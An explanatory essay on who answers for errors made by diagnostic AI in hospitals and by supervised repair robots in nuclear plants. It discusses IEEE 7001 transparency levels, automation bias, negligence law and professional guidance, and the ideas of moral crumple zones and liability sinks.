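# Who answers for the output: clinicians using diagnostic AI and engineers supervising robots in nuclear plants

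## What the clinician decides and what the robot supervisor decides

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help doctors read scans, estimate risks and reach diagnoses. Operators of nuclear plants send robots into areas where radiation would harm people. In both settings, the person in charge of the system is usually a domain expert user, someone who is responsible for its use and knows the field it works in (medicine or nuclear engineering) but not how its makers built it. Both kinds of system make mistakes, and people disagree about who should answer for them. Some say the expert should, a view rooted in malpractice law. Others would divide responsibility between the expert, the makers and the institutions that bought the system. Nuclear licensing suggests a third answer, that the organisation operating the plant should be responsible. How plausible each view looks depends on what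 the expert gets to decide and when.

### A flagged scan

A man arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness on one side of his body. The cause could be a blocked artery in the brain or a bleed. Doctors need to know quickly which it is, because the clot-dissolving drug they give for a blocked artery can make a bleed much worse. They order a CT scan, which uses X-rays to image the brain in slices. Before anyone looks at the images, a diagnostic AI (software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis for a particular patient) marks a small bright patch as a possible bleed. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, must decide whether the patch is blood, a harmless calcium deposit or a flaw in the image.

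Other people made decisions long before that one. The maker chose the scans used to train the software and set the threshold at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms. The maker also wrote the instructions for use. *Transparency in healthcare AI*, a study of how well such documents meet their users' needs, counts twelve pieces of information that the European Union's AI Act requires them to include. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, allowed the product onto the market. The hospital chose this product over others, connected it to its scanners and decided who sees a flag and how soon. The radiologist then studies the images, agrees or disagrees with the flag and signs a report, which the doctor at the bedside relies on to treat the patient.

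### A pipe in a radioactive area

An engineer at a nuclear plant suspects that a pipe has worn thin in a shielded room where even a short job would give a worker a serious dose of radiation. She has a supervised robot, which does some or all of a task itself while a person authorises and watches the work and can stop it. This one drives in on tracks, measures the pipe wall's thickness with an ultrasonic probe and clamps any leak it finds.

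The robot's maker has also settled a great deal in advance, such as what the robot does when it loses the radio signal and how much radiation its electronics should survive. The buyer is the licensee, the organisation that holds the licence to run the site and answers to the regulator for its safety. The licensee's staff write a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that an activity on the site is acceptably safe. The regulator (in Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation) can examine the safety case and stop work it finds unsafe. On the day of the entry, the engineer checks that conditions in the room match those in the safety case, that the robot is in working order and that there is a way to get it out. She then authorises or refuses the entry.

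If she authorises it, she then watches on camera as the robot moves round a fallen bracket, presses the probe to the pipe and closes the clamp. She has a stop button, but stopping is not always the safe choice. A halted robot may block the only way in, leave a clamp half closed, or force someone to fetch it from a room that people were meant to stay out of.

### Judging advice and deploying a machine

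The radiologist sees the output before anyone acts on it. If she notices that a flag is wrong, she can overrule it before it harms the patient. The engineer makes her main decision before the robot moves, when she approves a range of possible actions, most of which the robot won't take on a given day. By the time she sees a wrong movement on her screen, the robot has already made it, and she can only limit what follows.

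The difference between the two roles is one of degree. Much bleed-detection software also moves flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A patient whose bleed the software missed may then wait longer, and the radiologist cannot undo that delay by reading the scan correctly later. In the plant, the thickness readings serve as advice, which the engineer can check by repeating them or comparing them with older measurements before she relies on them. If the robot waited for her approval before each movement, she would be in nearly the same position as the radiologist, at least while the radio link held.

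There is some evidence, all of it from medicine, that people want to know more about a system the closer its role is to action. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports the minimum transparency a small panel would demand from clinical AI in five roles, on a scale from 1 to 10. After a technical briefing, the average was 6.54 for a system that informs patients, 7.18 for one that informs clinicians, 7.44 for triage, 7.68 for diagnosis and 7.71 for treatment. The averages rise in the expected order, but the steps are much smaller than the disagreement among panel members (standard deviations were typically 2 to 4 points), so the study treats the numbers as signals rather than estimates.

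### Automation bias

The power to overrule a system protects people only if the expert uses it when she should. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking, can keep her from doing so. A radiologist reading brain scans may report a bleed that is not there because the software marked the spot, or pass quickly over a scan the software did not flag and miss a bleed she would have found unaided. After authorising twenty uneventful entries, the engineer may check less before she signs for the next one, and watch the screen less closely once the robot is inside.

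Telling the expert more about why the system did what it did can backfire. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues list over-confidence among the unsolved problems of their own project. They cite an experiment in which tools for explaining a model left people too sure of it, and warn that such tools may add to automation bias. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means the expert follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Making the expert more trusting or more suspicious overall would not achieve that.

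### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the software fails to flag a thin bleed, the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and the patient dies after receiving the clot-dissolving drug. "Who was responsible?" could then mean any of four things.

- Causal responsibility is having helped to bring the outcome about. The maker's choice of training scans, the radiologist's report and the drug all did so.
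- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. The radiologist had to read the whole scan, flag or no flag.
- Moral responsibility means being a fit target of blame or praise. She deserves blame if she skipped images to finish early, and perhaps none if most careful colleagues would have missed the same bleed.
- Legal liability means being bound by law to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The hospital may have to pay the family although none of its managers did anything wrong.

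The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. In the plant, a failed sensor might cause the robot to crack the pipe after an entry that it was the engineer's job to authorise. A manager who knew about the sensor and kept quiet could deserve the blame, while the licensee bears the cost. Anyone who holds that "the expert should answer for the output" therefore needs to say which kind of responsibility they mean. One can consistently hold that a radiologist has a duty to check the output but doesn't deserve blame for every error she misses.

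### What IEEE 7001 requires

Working out any of this after an accident, or preventing the accident, requires information about why the system behaved as it did. The most general attempt to specify that information is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE published it in March 2022 and offers the text for free through its GET programme (IEEE, 2022). The standard applies to both robots and software, including medical diagnosis systems. One reason IEEE gives for the standard is that responsibility can be hard to attribute without transparency.

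The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". This wording comes from the August 2021 draft. Schor, Norval and colleagues used that draft in *Mind The Gap* (2024), a study of designers, and found no significant change in the relevant parts of the published text. The draft's glossary also warns against statements that are technically true but framed to mislead. An accuracy figure based only on easy scans would be a fair example.

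The standard defines "designers" unusually broadly, to include developers, builders, maintainers, operators and the people who procure systems for an organisation. By that definition the hospital, the licensee and the maker are all designers, and the standard is addressed to all of them.

IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* summarises what each of the five groups of stakeholders needs from the information. Users need to understand easily what the system is doing and why. People who validate or certify a system need to scrutinise its processes. Investigators need to trace the internal steps that led to an accident, and expert advisers in litigation need enough to inform their advice. The wider public, which would include the patient in the scanner and a worker who meets the robot in a corridor, needs to know broadly how such systems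 work. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) objects that in practice the standard offers the public only information about data privacy. This is a little too harsh, because the draft's first level for the public also requires a system to make clear that it is a machine, but a bystander does get much less information than a user.

The clinician and the engineer fit awkwardly into this scheme. Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, had pointed out in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that nobody would expect a patient to understand a diagnostic system's reasons as well as the doctor does. Yet the 2021 paper on the draft counts end users as non-experts and defines explainability as transparency that non-experts can use. It reserves the word "experts" for certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, which leaves no clear category for a radiologist,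 who is neither a layperson nor a certifier.

The published standard distinguishes non-expert users, domain experts and superusers (in computing, generally people with wider access to a system than ordinary users). *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, shows why a separate category for domain experts is useful. It contrasts an engineer debugging a system with a clinical pharmacologist checking its answers about drug interactions, two experts who would each find the other's report close to useless. The engineer gets the probabilities the model assigned to individual pieces of text, while the pharmacologist gets scores for how faithfully an answer follows authoritative sources and a check on whether several independent evaluators agree.

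For every stakeholder group the standard has a scale from 0 to 5. Applied to the scan and the pipe, the levels for users would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the user gets | Bleed-detection software | Pipe robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | A flag and no documents | A robot and no manual |
| 1 | General principles of operation, with scenarios | A guide to how the software finds bleeds and what it does with a blurred scan | A manual on how the robot behaves, for instance when it loses its signal |
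| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice scans that show when a flag appears | A simulation of the room and the robot in it |
| 3 | A brief account, on request, of the latest action | Why it flagged this scan | Why it has just turned back |
| 4 | A brief account, on request, of what it does in a given situation ("what if") | Whether it would flag a fainter patch | What it would do if the clamp slipped |
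| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Commentary that grows fuller on difficult scans | A running account that grows fuller close to the pipe |

The levels suit the two experts differently. The radiologist can use an account of the latest action because she has not yet signed her report. The engineer gets that account only after the robot has moved, so it can help her decide whether to press the button but not whether to send the robot in. For that decision she needs levels 1, 2 and 4, which describe behaviour in advance.

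A system meets a level if that level's property is demonstrably present. As Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single stakeholder group, so they call a bare claim of compliance misleading. Designers are supposed to use an ethical risk assessment to choose the level for each group. In a worked example, an imaginary maker of hospital cleaning robots chooses levels 1 and 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. For accident investigators, the maker chooses level 3, a data log that follows an established format and includes the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 would add the reasons for those decisions. A robot that repairs pipes in a radioactive room surely calls for higher levels than a floor cleaner does, but the designer decides how much higher.

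Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, report that a medical example in the standard's appendix sets levels 1 to 4 for clinicians who use a diagnostic system, which cover an interactive account of how the system works in general and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. They think this leaves out too much, because a clinician would also want to know how confident the system was, how far an explanation holds beyond the current case, and what would have had to be different for the system to make another recommendation.

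Their most serious complaint concerns veracity, their term for whether an explanation matches the real reasons for the output. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues thought that answering "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Fluent answers are now easy to get. When Winikoff and colleagues questioned ChatGPT about its travel recommendations, its explanations were better than they had expected, but they found no information on any steps taken to make those explanations match the actual reasons. They propose a test that would work well for scans. The tester picks two cases on which the system behaves differently and asks it to explain one of them. If the explanation mentions only features that the two cases share, it cannot be the whole reason. A system could meet the standard's wording for level 3 and still fail this test.

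Designers also have doubts. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 of them and interviewed 22, showing each interviewee one of the first three user levels and one of the standard's example scenarios. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and about a third rejected it. One engineer said no one could tell whether a product met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. The scenarios concerned video moderation and credit scoring, and most of the interviewees worked for small European companies, so the results apply only loosely to hospitals and nuclear sites. The engineer's complaint still applies rather well, since a radiologist and her patient would need different documents for each to have "accessible information".

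The user levels also contain little about how well a system works, as opposed to how it works. The scoresheet that Winikoff and colleagues propose covers both. Under the draft, certifiers receive the evidence that a system has passed its tests. A hospital could buy software that meets level 4 for users and answers every "why" and "what if" question, and the radiologist might still not know what percentage of bleeds it misses.

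## The view that the clinician who acts on the advice answers for it

Many doctors, medical regulators and lawyers think the radiologist should answer for the report she signs, regardless of how the software reached its result. They see a diagnostic AI as one more instrument. A radiologist who misreads a blurred X-ray can't blame the machine, and on this view she can't blame the software for a misleading flag either.

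### Why the clinician

The best argument for this view is that the clinician can get more information about the patient than the software can. The software has the scan, but she can also learn that the patient had brain surgery last year, compare the images with older ones, and ring the emergency department to ask how his weakness began. If the software marks a bright patch as blood, she may recognise it as material a surgeon left there.

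She is also well placed to stop a mistake. The maker's engineers finished their work months earlier and will never see this scan. The doctor at the bedside could question the report, but he asked for it because he relies on her reading, so an error she misses will probably reach the patient.

Clinicians are trained and licensed to make this kind of judgement, and a medical board can revoke the licence of one who makes it carelessly. No board can do this to a program, and nobody can sue a program in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, confirmed in July 2026 that AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's account of the group's legal statement, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

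The patient also gets one identifiable person to hold to account. If his family want to know why the report was wrong, they can ask the clinician who wrote it. If they had to deal with the maker, the hospital's IT department and whoever set the threshold, each might blame the others.

Surgeons seem to accept this view. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes focus groups that the legal scholar Sara Gerke and her team held with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. The surgeons generally agreed that final responsibility stays with them when they use AI, though some wanted to share it when they had properly followed the system's instructions. The sample is too small to represent the profession.

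Holders of this view expect the clinician to judge the advice with proper care and to be able to give her reasons, but not to be right every time. In the terms used earlier, they assign her role responsibility for the decision. In their view, she is open to blame and legal liability only if she performs that role badly.

### What the professional bodies require

The fullest rules of this kind come from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Under the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any resulting harm. The policy doesn't bind the state boards, but those boards decide whether a doctor keeps her licence.

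FSMB says a doctor who follows the system's advice should be prepared to explain why, and that following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the advice should write down her reason, which should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care. She can't simply ignore an output once she has it. Taken literally, this means a lot of writing for a radiologist who reads dozens of scans a day.

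FSMB also expects doctors to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs so that they can judge how reliable it is. That would be hard for a doctor working alone, and FSMB asks hospitals and insurers that select AI tools to give doctors training and access to performance reports. It doesn't say how responsible the doctor is if the reports aren't provided.

In Britain the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, takes a similar position in less detail. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and says they should discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. Developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a technology also remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. So the radiologist answers for her reading of the flag, but the testing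 that should have shown how often flags are wrong is the responsibility of whoever tested the tool.

Doctors in New Zealand received similar guidance in March 2026. Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, a doctor remains responsible for all her clinical decisions and should satisfy herself that a tool is safe and suitable for each patient.

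Other bodies have become more cautious about placing this much responsibility on one person. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators. The participants, mostly patients and regulators, favoured applying existing professional standards to AI over inventing new ones. But the workshop also pointed away from holding frontline staff solely responsible for risks that arise elsewhere in the system. The organisers had not invited the professional bodies that speak for clinicians, so this view did not come from those bodies defending their members. In its *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare*, the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, says it wants the law to make developers accountable and to let doctors challenge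 AI decisions.

*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft guidance with a particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The 2024 policy assumes that a doctor considers the output and decides what to do with it. If no doctor does, it is unclear whose rationale a board would ask for.

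Few of these rules have been tested in a real dispute. According to Patient Safety Learning, the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two.

### What a patient has to prove

Medical boards discipline doctors, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue or settle with someone who fears a lawsuit. In a negligence claim, the patient must prove four things, which are much the same in England and the United States, though the tests differ in detail.

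- Duty: the defendant owed him a duty of care. A radiologist who reports a patient's scan clearly does.
- Breach: she fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct that negligence law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances.
- Causation: the breach made the difference. He must show that with proper care he would probably have escaped the harm.
- Damage: he actually suffered harm.

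Duty and damage are clear in the case of the patient who died after the software and the radiologist both missed his thin bleed. On breach, other radiologists would testify about whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed. On causation, the family would have to show that he would probably have lived if she had reported it, and without that the claim would fail even if she had been careless.

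English courts judge breach of duty by two cases, which the legal scholar Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a relaxant drug or held him down. Medical opinion then differed about both precautions, and the doctors were not negligent, because they had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added, or at least made explicit, that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an illogical practice by showing that many of her colleagues follow it.

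No English court has yet applied these tests to clinical AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, says in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still apply, and that clinicians should check an AI result before acting on it "as with any other test or result". The taskforce's statement, which does not bind the courts, takes a similar view. According to Clyde & Co's summary, a professional who doesn't understand her tool well enough may struggle to argue that she used it with reasonable care, and one who doesn't oversee its outputs properly also risks being found negligent.

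In a September 2026 opinion article, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites the article.

### Following and rejecting advice

The radiologist can follow or reject the software's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. The table shows where that leaves her.

| What she does | Example | Can she be liable now? | If using the software becomes normal practice |
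|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | It flags a bleed and she reports it | No, her decision did no harm | No |
| Follows wrong advice | It does not flag a thin bleed and she reports a clear scan | Yes, if a competent radiologist would have found the bleed anyway | Still yes if she skipped her own check, but reliance is easier to defend |
| Rejects right advice | It flags a bleed and she calls it calcium | Yes, if no responsible body of radiologists would have read the patch that way | Yes, and she needs a good reason for overruling the flag |
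| Rejects wrong advice | It flags calcium and she reports a clear scan | No, her decision did no harm | No |

In negligence, the clinician risks liability only if she was both wrong and careless. A medical board following FSMB's policy could still object if she followed correct advice without thinking.

A clinician who overrules an AI's correct warning of a bleed looks worse in court than one who misses the same bleed unaided, because the patient's lawyers can show that the clinician had a warning on screen. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that, in American experiments, lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors rejected AI advice.

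Treatment advice creates a different pressure, because following it can mean departing from accepted practice. Suppose a system recommends withholding the clot-dissolving drug from a patient who should have it under the usual guidelines. If the doctor gives the drug and the patient bleeds, she will probably be safe from a negligence claim because she followed accepted practice. If she withholds it on the system's advice and the patient is left disabled, she must defend her departure from that practice. She is legally safer ignoring the system, even if it has been right more often than the guidelines. Gerke makes this point in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, warning that doctors may avoid correct recommendations that depart from the standard of care. She thinks the safest legal course for now is to use AI to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. Doctors who use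 it only this way will disregard the advice that would have been most useful to their patients.

### When using the software becomes normal

The standard of care changes with practice. If most competent radiologists come to read brain scans with the software, one who works without it may have to justify that choice. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce says, as an example, that a court might criticise a radiologist for not using a system that is effective at finding cancers, especially if her refusal did not withstand logical analysis.

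English judges have already scrutinized doctors who didn't use available diagnostic technology. Berz cites the 1999 case *Marriott*, in which not referring a patient was logically indefensible because the possible harm, though unlikely, was so serious.

A patient suing because nobody switched on the software would have difficulty proving causation. He would need to show that it would have found the tumour and that a reasonable doctor would then have acted on it. By the time of the trial, the maker may have updated the product several times. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tool and version they are using at any time, mainly to help them defend claims, but the records could also help patients.

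This shift may come faster in the United States because lawyers are changing how they define the standard of care. American courts have traditionally relied heavily on custom, meaning what doctors usually do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law carry weight with courts, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. According to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, from the law school at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, section 5 of the restatement adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which custom informs but does not determine. Juries may therefore find that a customary practice was not good enough.

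Suppose good evidence shows that bleed-detection software prevents deaths, but only a fifth of hospitals have bought it. A radiologist without the software would not be liable for lacking it under a standard based strictly on custom, but under the restatement a patient's lawyer could put the evidence to a jury and argue that reasonable doctors would have acted on it. She might fairly reply that she doesn't control the hospital's budget. The restatement is not itself law. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt it at different times and to varying degrees, and warn that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

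Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that doctors could look negligent for not using AI or careless for relying on it too heavily. At the time, she knew of no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central.

### Software that beats the average doctor

This view is hardest to defend when a system is better than doctors at the task, which is no longer a remote possibility. Berz describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better still, because people and AI made different mistakes. Some legal scholars, including Michael Froomkin and colleagues, have argued that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas once they are demonstrably better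 than human diagnosticians.

Berz separates the question of when a doctor may or must use a diagnostic AI from the question of how far she must defer to its output once she uses it. Berz bases both answers on the claim that a reasonable decision is not the same as the decision with the best average results. The standard in negligence law is what a doctor could reasonably understand and act on with the particular patient, and average results are only part of that.

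In Berz's account, a doctor may use a system if regulators have approved it, the patient has given valid consent, and using it is sound clinical judgement. She is obliged to use it only if, in addition, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service, has endorsed it, and she can find out what it is for, what data it is based on and where it performs badly. Once those conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use it has to give a reason. Acceptable reasons include that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but unease about computers is not sufficient.

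Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow the output only if she can understand in clinical terms why the system produced it. Even then, she may depart from it for good reasons. If the output contradicts the other clinical evidence, following it blindly may be negligent.

Some invented figures show why the average can mislead. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients with brain bleeds in a year, 100 of whom have had brain surgery before. Its radiologists find 90% of the bleeds in both groups, or 900 in all. The software finds 95% in the 900 patients without earlier surgery but only 60% in the 100 with it, or 915 in all (855 plus 60), so it is better on average. If the radiologists always deferred to the software, they would find 15 more bleeds a year, but they would miss 40 in the patients who had had surgery instead of 10. If they deferred to it only for the other patients, they would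 find 945 (855 plus 90).

Berz objects to blanket deference partly because it can sacrifice patients from minorities or with rare conditions to raise the total number of bleeds found. That's a serious objection, but refusing to defer also harms patients. In the example, radiologists who ignored the software would miss 45 bleeds in ordinary patients that it would have found. The best policy depends on knowing where the software is weak. If nobody can tell the radiologists that, they have to choose between deferring, which finds 915 bleeds, and ignoring the software, which finds 900. It isn't obvious that a reasonable doctor would ignore it.

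She argues less convincingly that a doctor who declined to defer to the software was negligent only if it was better than that particular doctor. As she herself explains, negligence law uses an objective standard so that courts need not adjust it to each defendant's ability. A brilliant radiologist might reasonably trust her own judgment over the software's, but a mediocre one can't demand that the court compare the software with her. If the software clearly outperforms the reasonably competent radiologist, the mediocre one would need another reason for overruling it.

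High accuracy also doesn't mean a particular flag is likely to be right. Berz gives the example of breast screening in a group where 1% of women have cancer, with a test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So only 90 of the 981 flags, about 9%, are correct. A radiologist who overrules most of these flags after a careful look is doing her job. If she couldn't overrule them, hundreds of healthy women would go on to further tests.

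Software that is more accurate on average gives the radiologist a strong reason to look at its findings and a weaker reason to accept them over her own reading. How much weaker depends on whether she can tell when the software is wrong and when she is. If software improves until her corrections mostly make the results worse, there will be much less reason to leave the decision with her.

### Answering for what she cannot inspect

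Critics of this view object that it is unfair to make clinicians answer for results they can't inspect. A radiologist can see the mark that the AI puts on a scan, but she can't follow the millions of calculations behind it, and she wouldn't have time to even if the maker published them.

The usual reply is that doctors already rely on drugs and tests without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A doctor who treats a high potassium level usually can't describe the chemistry of the laboratory's analyser, but she knows that the reading comes out too high if blood cells burst in the sample, and she repeats the test if the number doesn't fit the patient. She answers for that judgement, which she can make without knowing the chemistry.

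This is a good reply, but it shows that a doctor can do without knowing how a tool works only if she knows how well it performs. Berz argues that a doctor who doesn't know the details of a drug trial can still rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, but that the marks a device needs for sale in Britain or the EU give no comparable assurance about AI. Berz adds that doctors can seldom tell whether the training data resembled their own patients. Repeating the test is also less useful than in the laboratory. A second blood sample is a fairly independent check, but running the same scan through the same software again will often reproduce the same mistake, so the radiologist needs a different check, such as her own reading or another kind of scan.

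More questionably, FSMB says that when an algorithm is too complex to understand, a doctor need not explain it step by step but should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. Doctors aren't asked for a similar explanation of how aspirin works when they prescribe it. If the software provides no faithful explanation, the requirement encourages her to make up a plausible one. It would be more honest to write that she doesn't know why the software marked the patch, and that she agreed because the patch was as dense as fresh blood and had not been there on an older scan. Berz allows for this, arguing that it is reasonable to rely on an AI's conclusion if conventional tests independently confirm it, however obscure the system is.

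If a clinician keeps poor records, a court may hold that against her. Berz cites *Keefe*, in which the court judged a worker's evidence about noise more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out the noise assessments the law required. She argues that courts could treat missing AI records similarly if the defendant had a duty to keep them. In the EU, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

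American law normally requires a company that sells a dangerous product to warn the person who will use it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet that duty by warning the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risk for the individual patient and tell him what he needs to know. If the doctrine were applied to diagnostic AI, once the maker had warned the radiologist that its software often misses bleeds after surgery, she would be responsible for acting on the warning.

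Gerke wants AI devices to carry clear labels, like those on food, describing their training data, limitations and updates. Medical Economics points out that much of the risk would still rest with physicians under this doctrine. Better labels might increase their share, since a doctor who has read a warning has less excuse for ignoring it. But the doctrine protects a maker only if its warning was adequate. If the maker knew that its software found only 60% of bleeds after surgery and left the figure out, it can't blame the radiologist for not knowing.

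Suppose the maker did warn her properly, and she used the software as instructed and read the scan carefully, but she still missed the thin bleed, as most of her colleagues would have. Her lawyers would argue that she had not breached her duty of care, and the claim against her would probably fail. Clyde & Co expect patients in this position to turn to the companies that developed or supplied the tool. The family would have one identifiable person to question, and she could give a good account of what she did, but they would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

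## The view that makers and hospitals should share the responsibility

People who favour shared responsibility think the radiologist, the maker and the hospital should each answer for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented but neglected to. The radiologist's part is to read the scan in front of her with proper care. If a court finds that the radiologist who missed the thin bleed did so, supporters of this view would next ask what the maker and the hospital could have done. A maker that knows its software finds only 60% of bleeds after brain surgery can warn its customers or retrain the software. A hospital can test the product on its own old scans before switching it on, and can give its radiologists enough time to check the results.

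The principle predates medical AI. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a diagnostic system's threshold is badly chosen, that is usually the maker, which can correct it once for every hospital, while thousands of radiologists would have to allow for it on every scan. Calabresi wanted to reduce the number and cost of accidents, whereas later writers on automation have worried more about fairness to the person operating the system.

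### Gaps, crumple zones and sinks

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named one version of the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they know what it will do and can control it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so neither deserves blame for the result, and that blaming the machine makes no sense. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

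This argument gives awkward support to the sharing view, because by its reasoning the maker is no more responsible than the doctor. It also fits diagnostic AI less well than it seems to. Most such software stops learning before it reaches a hospital and changes only when the maker issues an update. The maker can't predict which bleeds the software will miss, but it can measure how many it misses in every hundred, and in which kinds of patients. A company can answer for its decision to sell software with a known error rate. A gap in moral responsibility may remain for failures that no reasonable testing would have revealed. The law can still make the maker pay for those, since legal liability doesn't require blame.

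In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people can blame the wrong person when technology fails. A human operator can absorb the blame, even after having little control over what the technology did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only whether the system had sent the command. Believing the reactor had too much water, the operators cut back its emergency cooling. Another case is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a little over four minutes to work out what was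 happening.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea of a moral crumple zone, so they don't show how often one occurs. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island looked beyond the operators and criticised their training, the control room, the company and the regulator. A radiologist also has more control than the pilots had, because she can look at the scan for longer or ask a colleague. Anyone who calls her a moral crumple zone has to show that a competent radiologist in her position had little chance of noticing the error.

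Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to British medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that giving the clinician the final say reduces her to a "sense check" on the system while she remains legally responsible for the whole decision. She absorbs liability for a recommendation she did not control or fully understand, roughly as a heat sink absorbs heat from a circuit. They also point out that clinicians suffer distress after harming a patient, and that checking software leaves them less time to find out what the patient wants.

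In England's National Health Service, "liability" is a slightly misleading word for what a hospital doctor faces, because she seldom pays damages herself. Her employer answers for her negligence, and a state scheme covers the cost. She is more likely to face a complaint to her regulator, difficult questions at an inquest and her own guilt. Making the software company pay more of the damages would help the health service's budget but do little to protect her from these other consequences.

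In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that hospitals unreasonably expect doctors to reduce their errors by using AI and also to know every time whether to rely on it. They connect this expectation to an old habit of crediting doctors with superhuman powers. Their proposed remedies are mostly steps for hospitals to take, such as providing checklists for weighing AI advice, training with simulated cases, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

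The paper is a short opinion piece and reports no new experiment. Doctors faced a version of this dilemma long before AI, whenever a colleague gave a second opinion. But a doctor usually learns over the years which colleague to trust about what, and she can ask him why he thinks so. Learning the same about software would take hundreds of cases, which the hospital is much better placed to collect than she is. That is a good reason to require the hospital to collect them, whether or not it also pays when something goes wrong.

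### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, has turned these complaints into a programme for lawmakers. Physicians would gain most from this programme, so the AMA's arguments deserve the same scrutiny as a software company's. In October 2026 the AMA announced a framework for clinical AI liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the underlying rule is that accountability should rest with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

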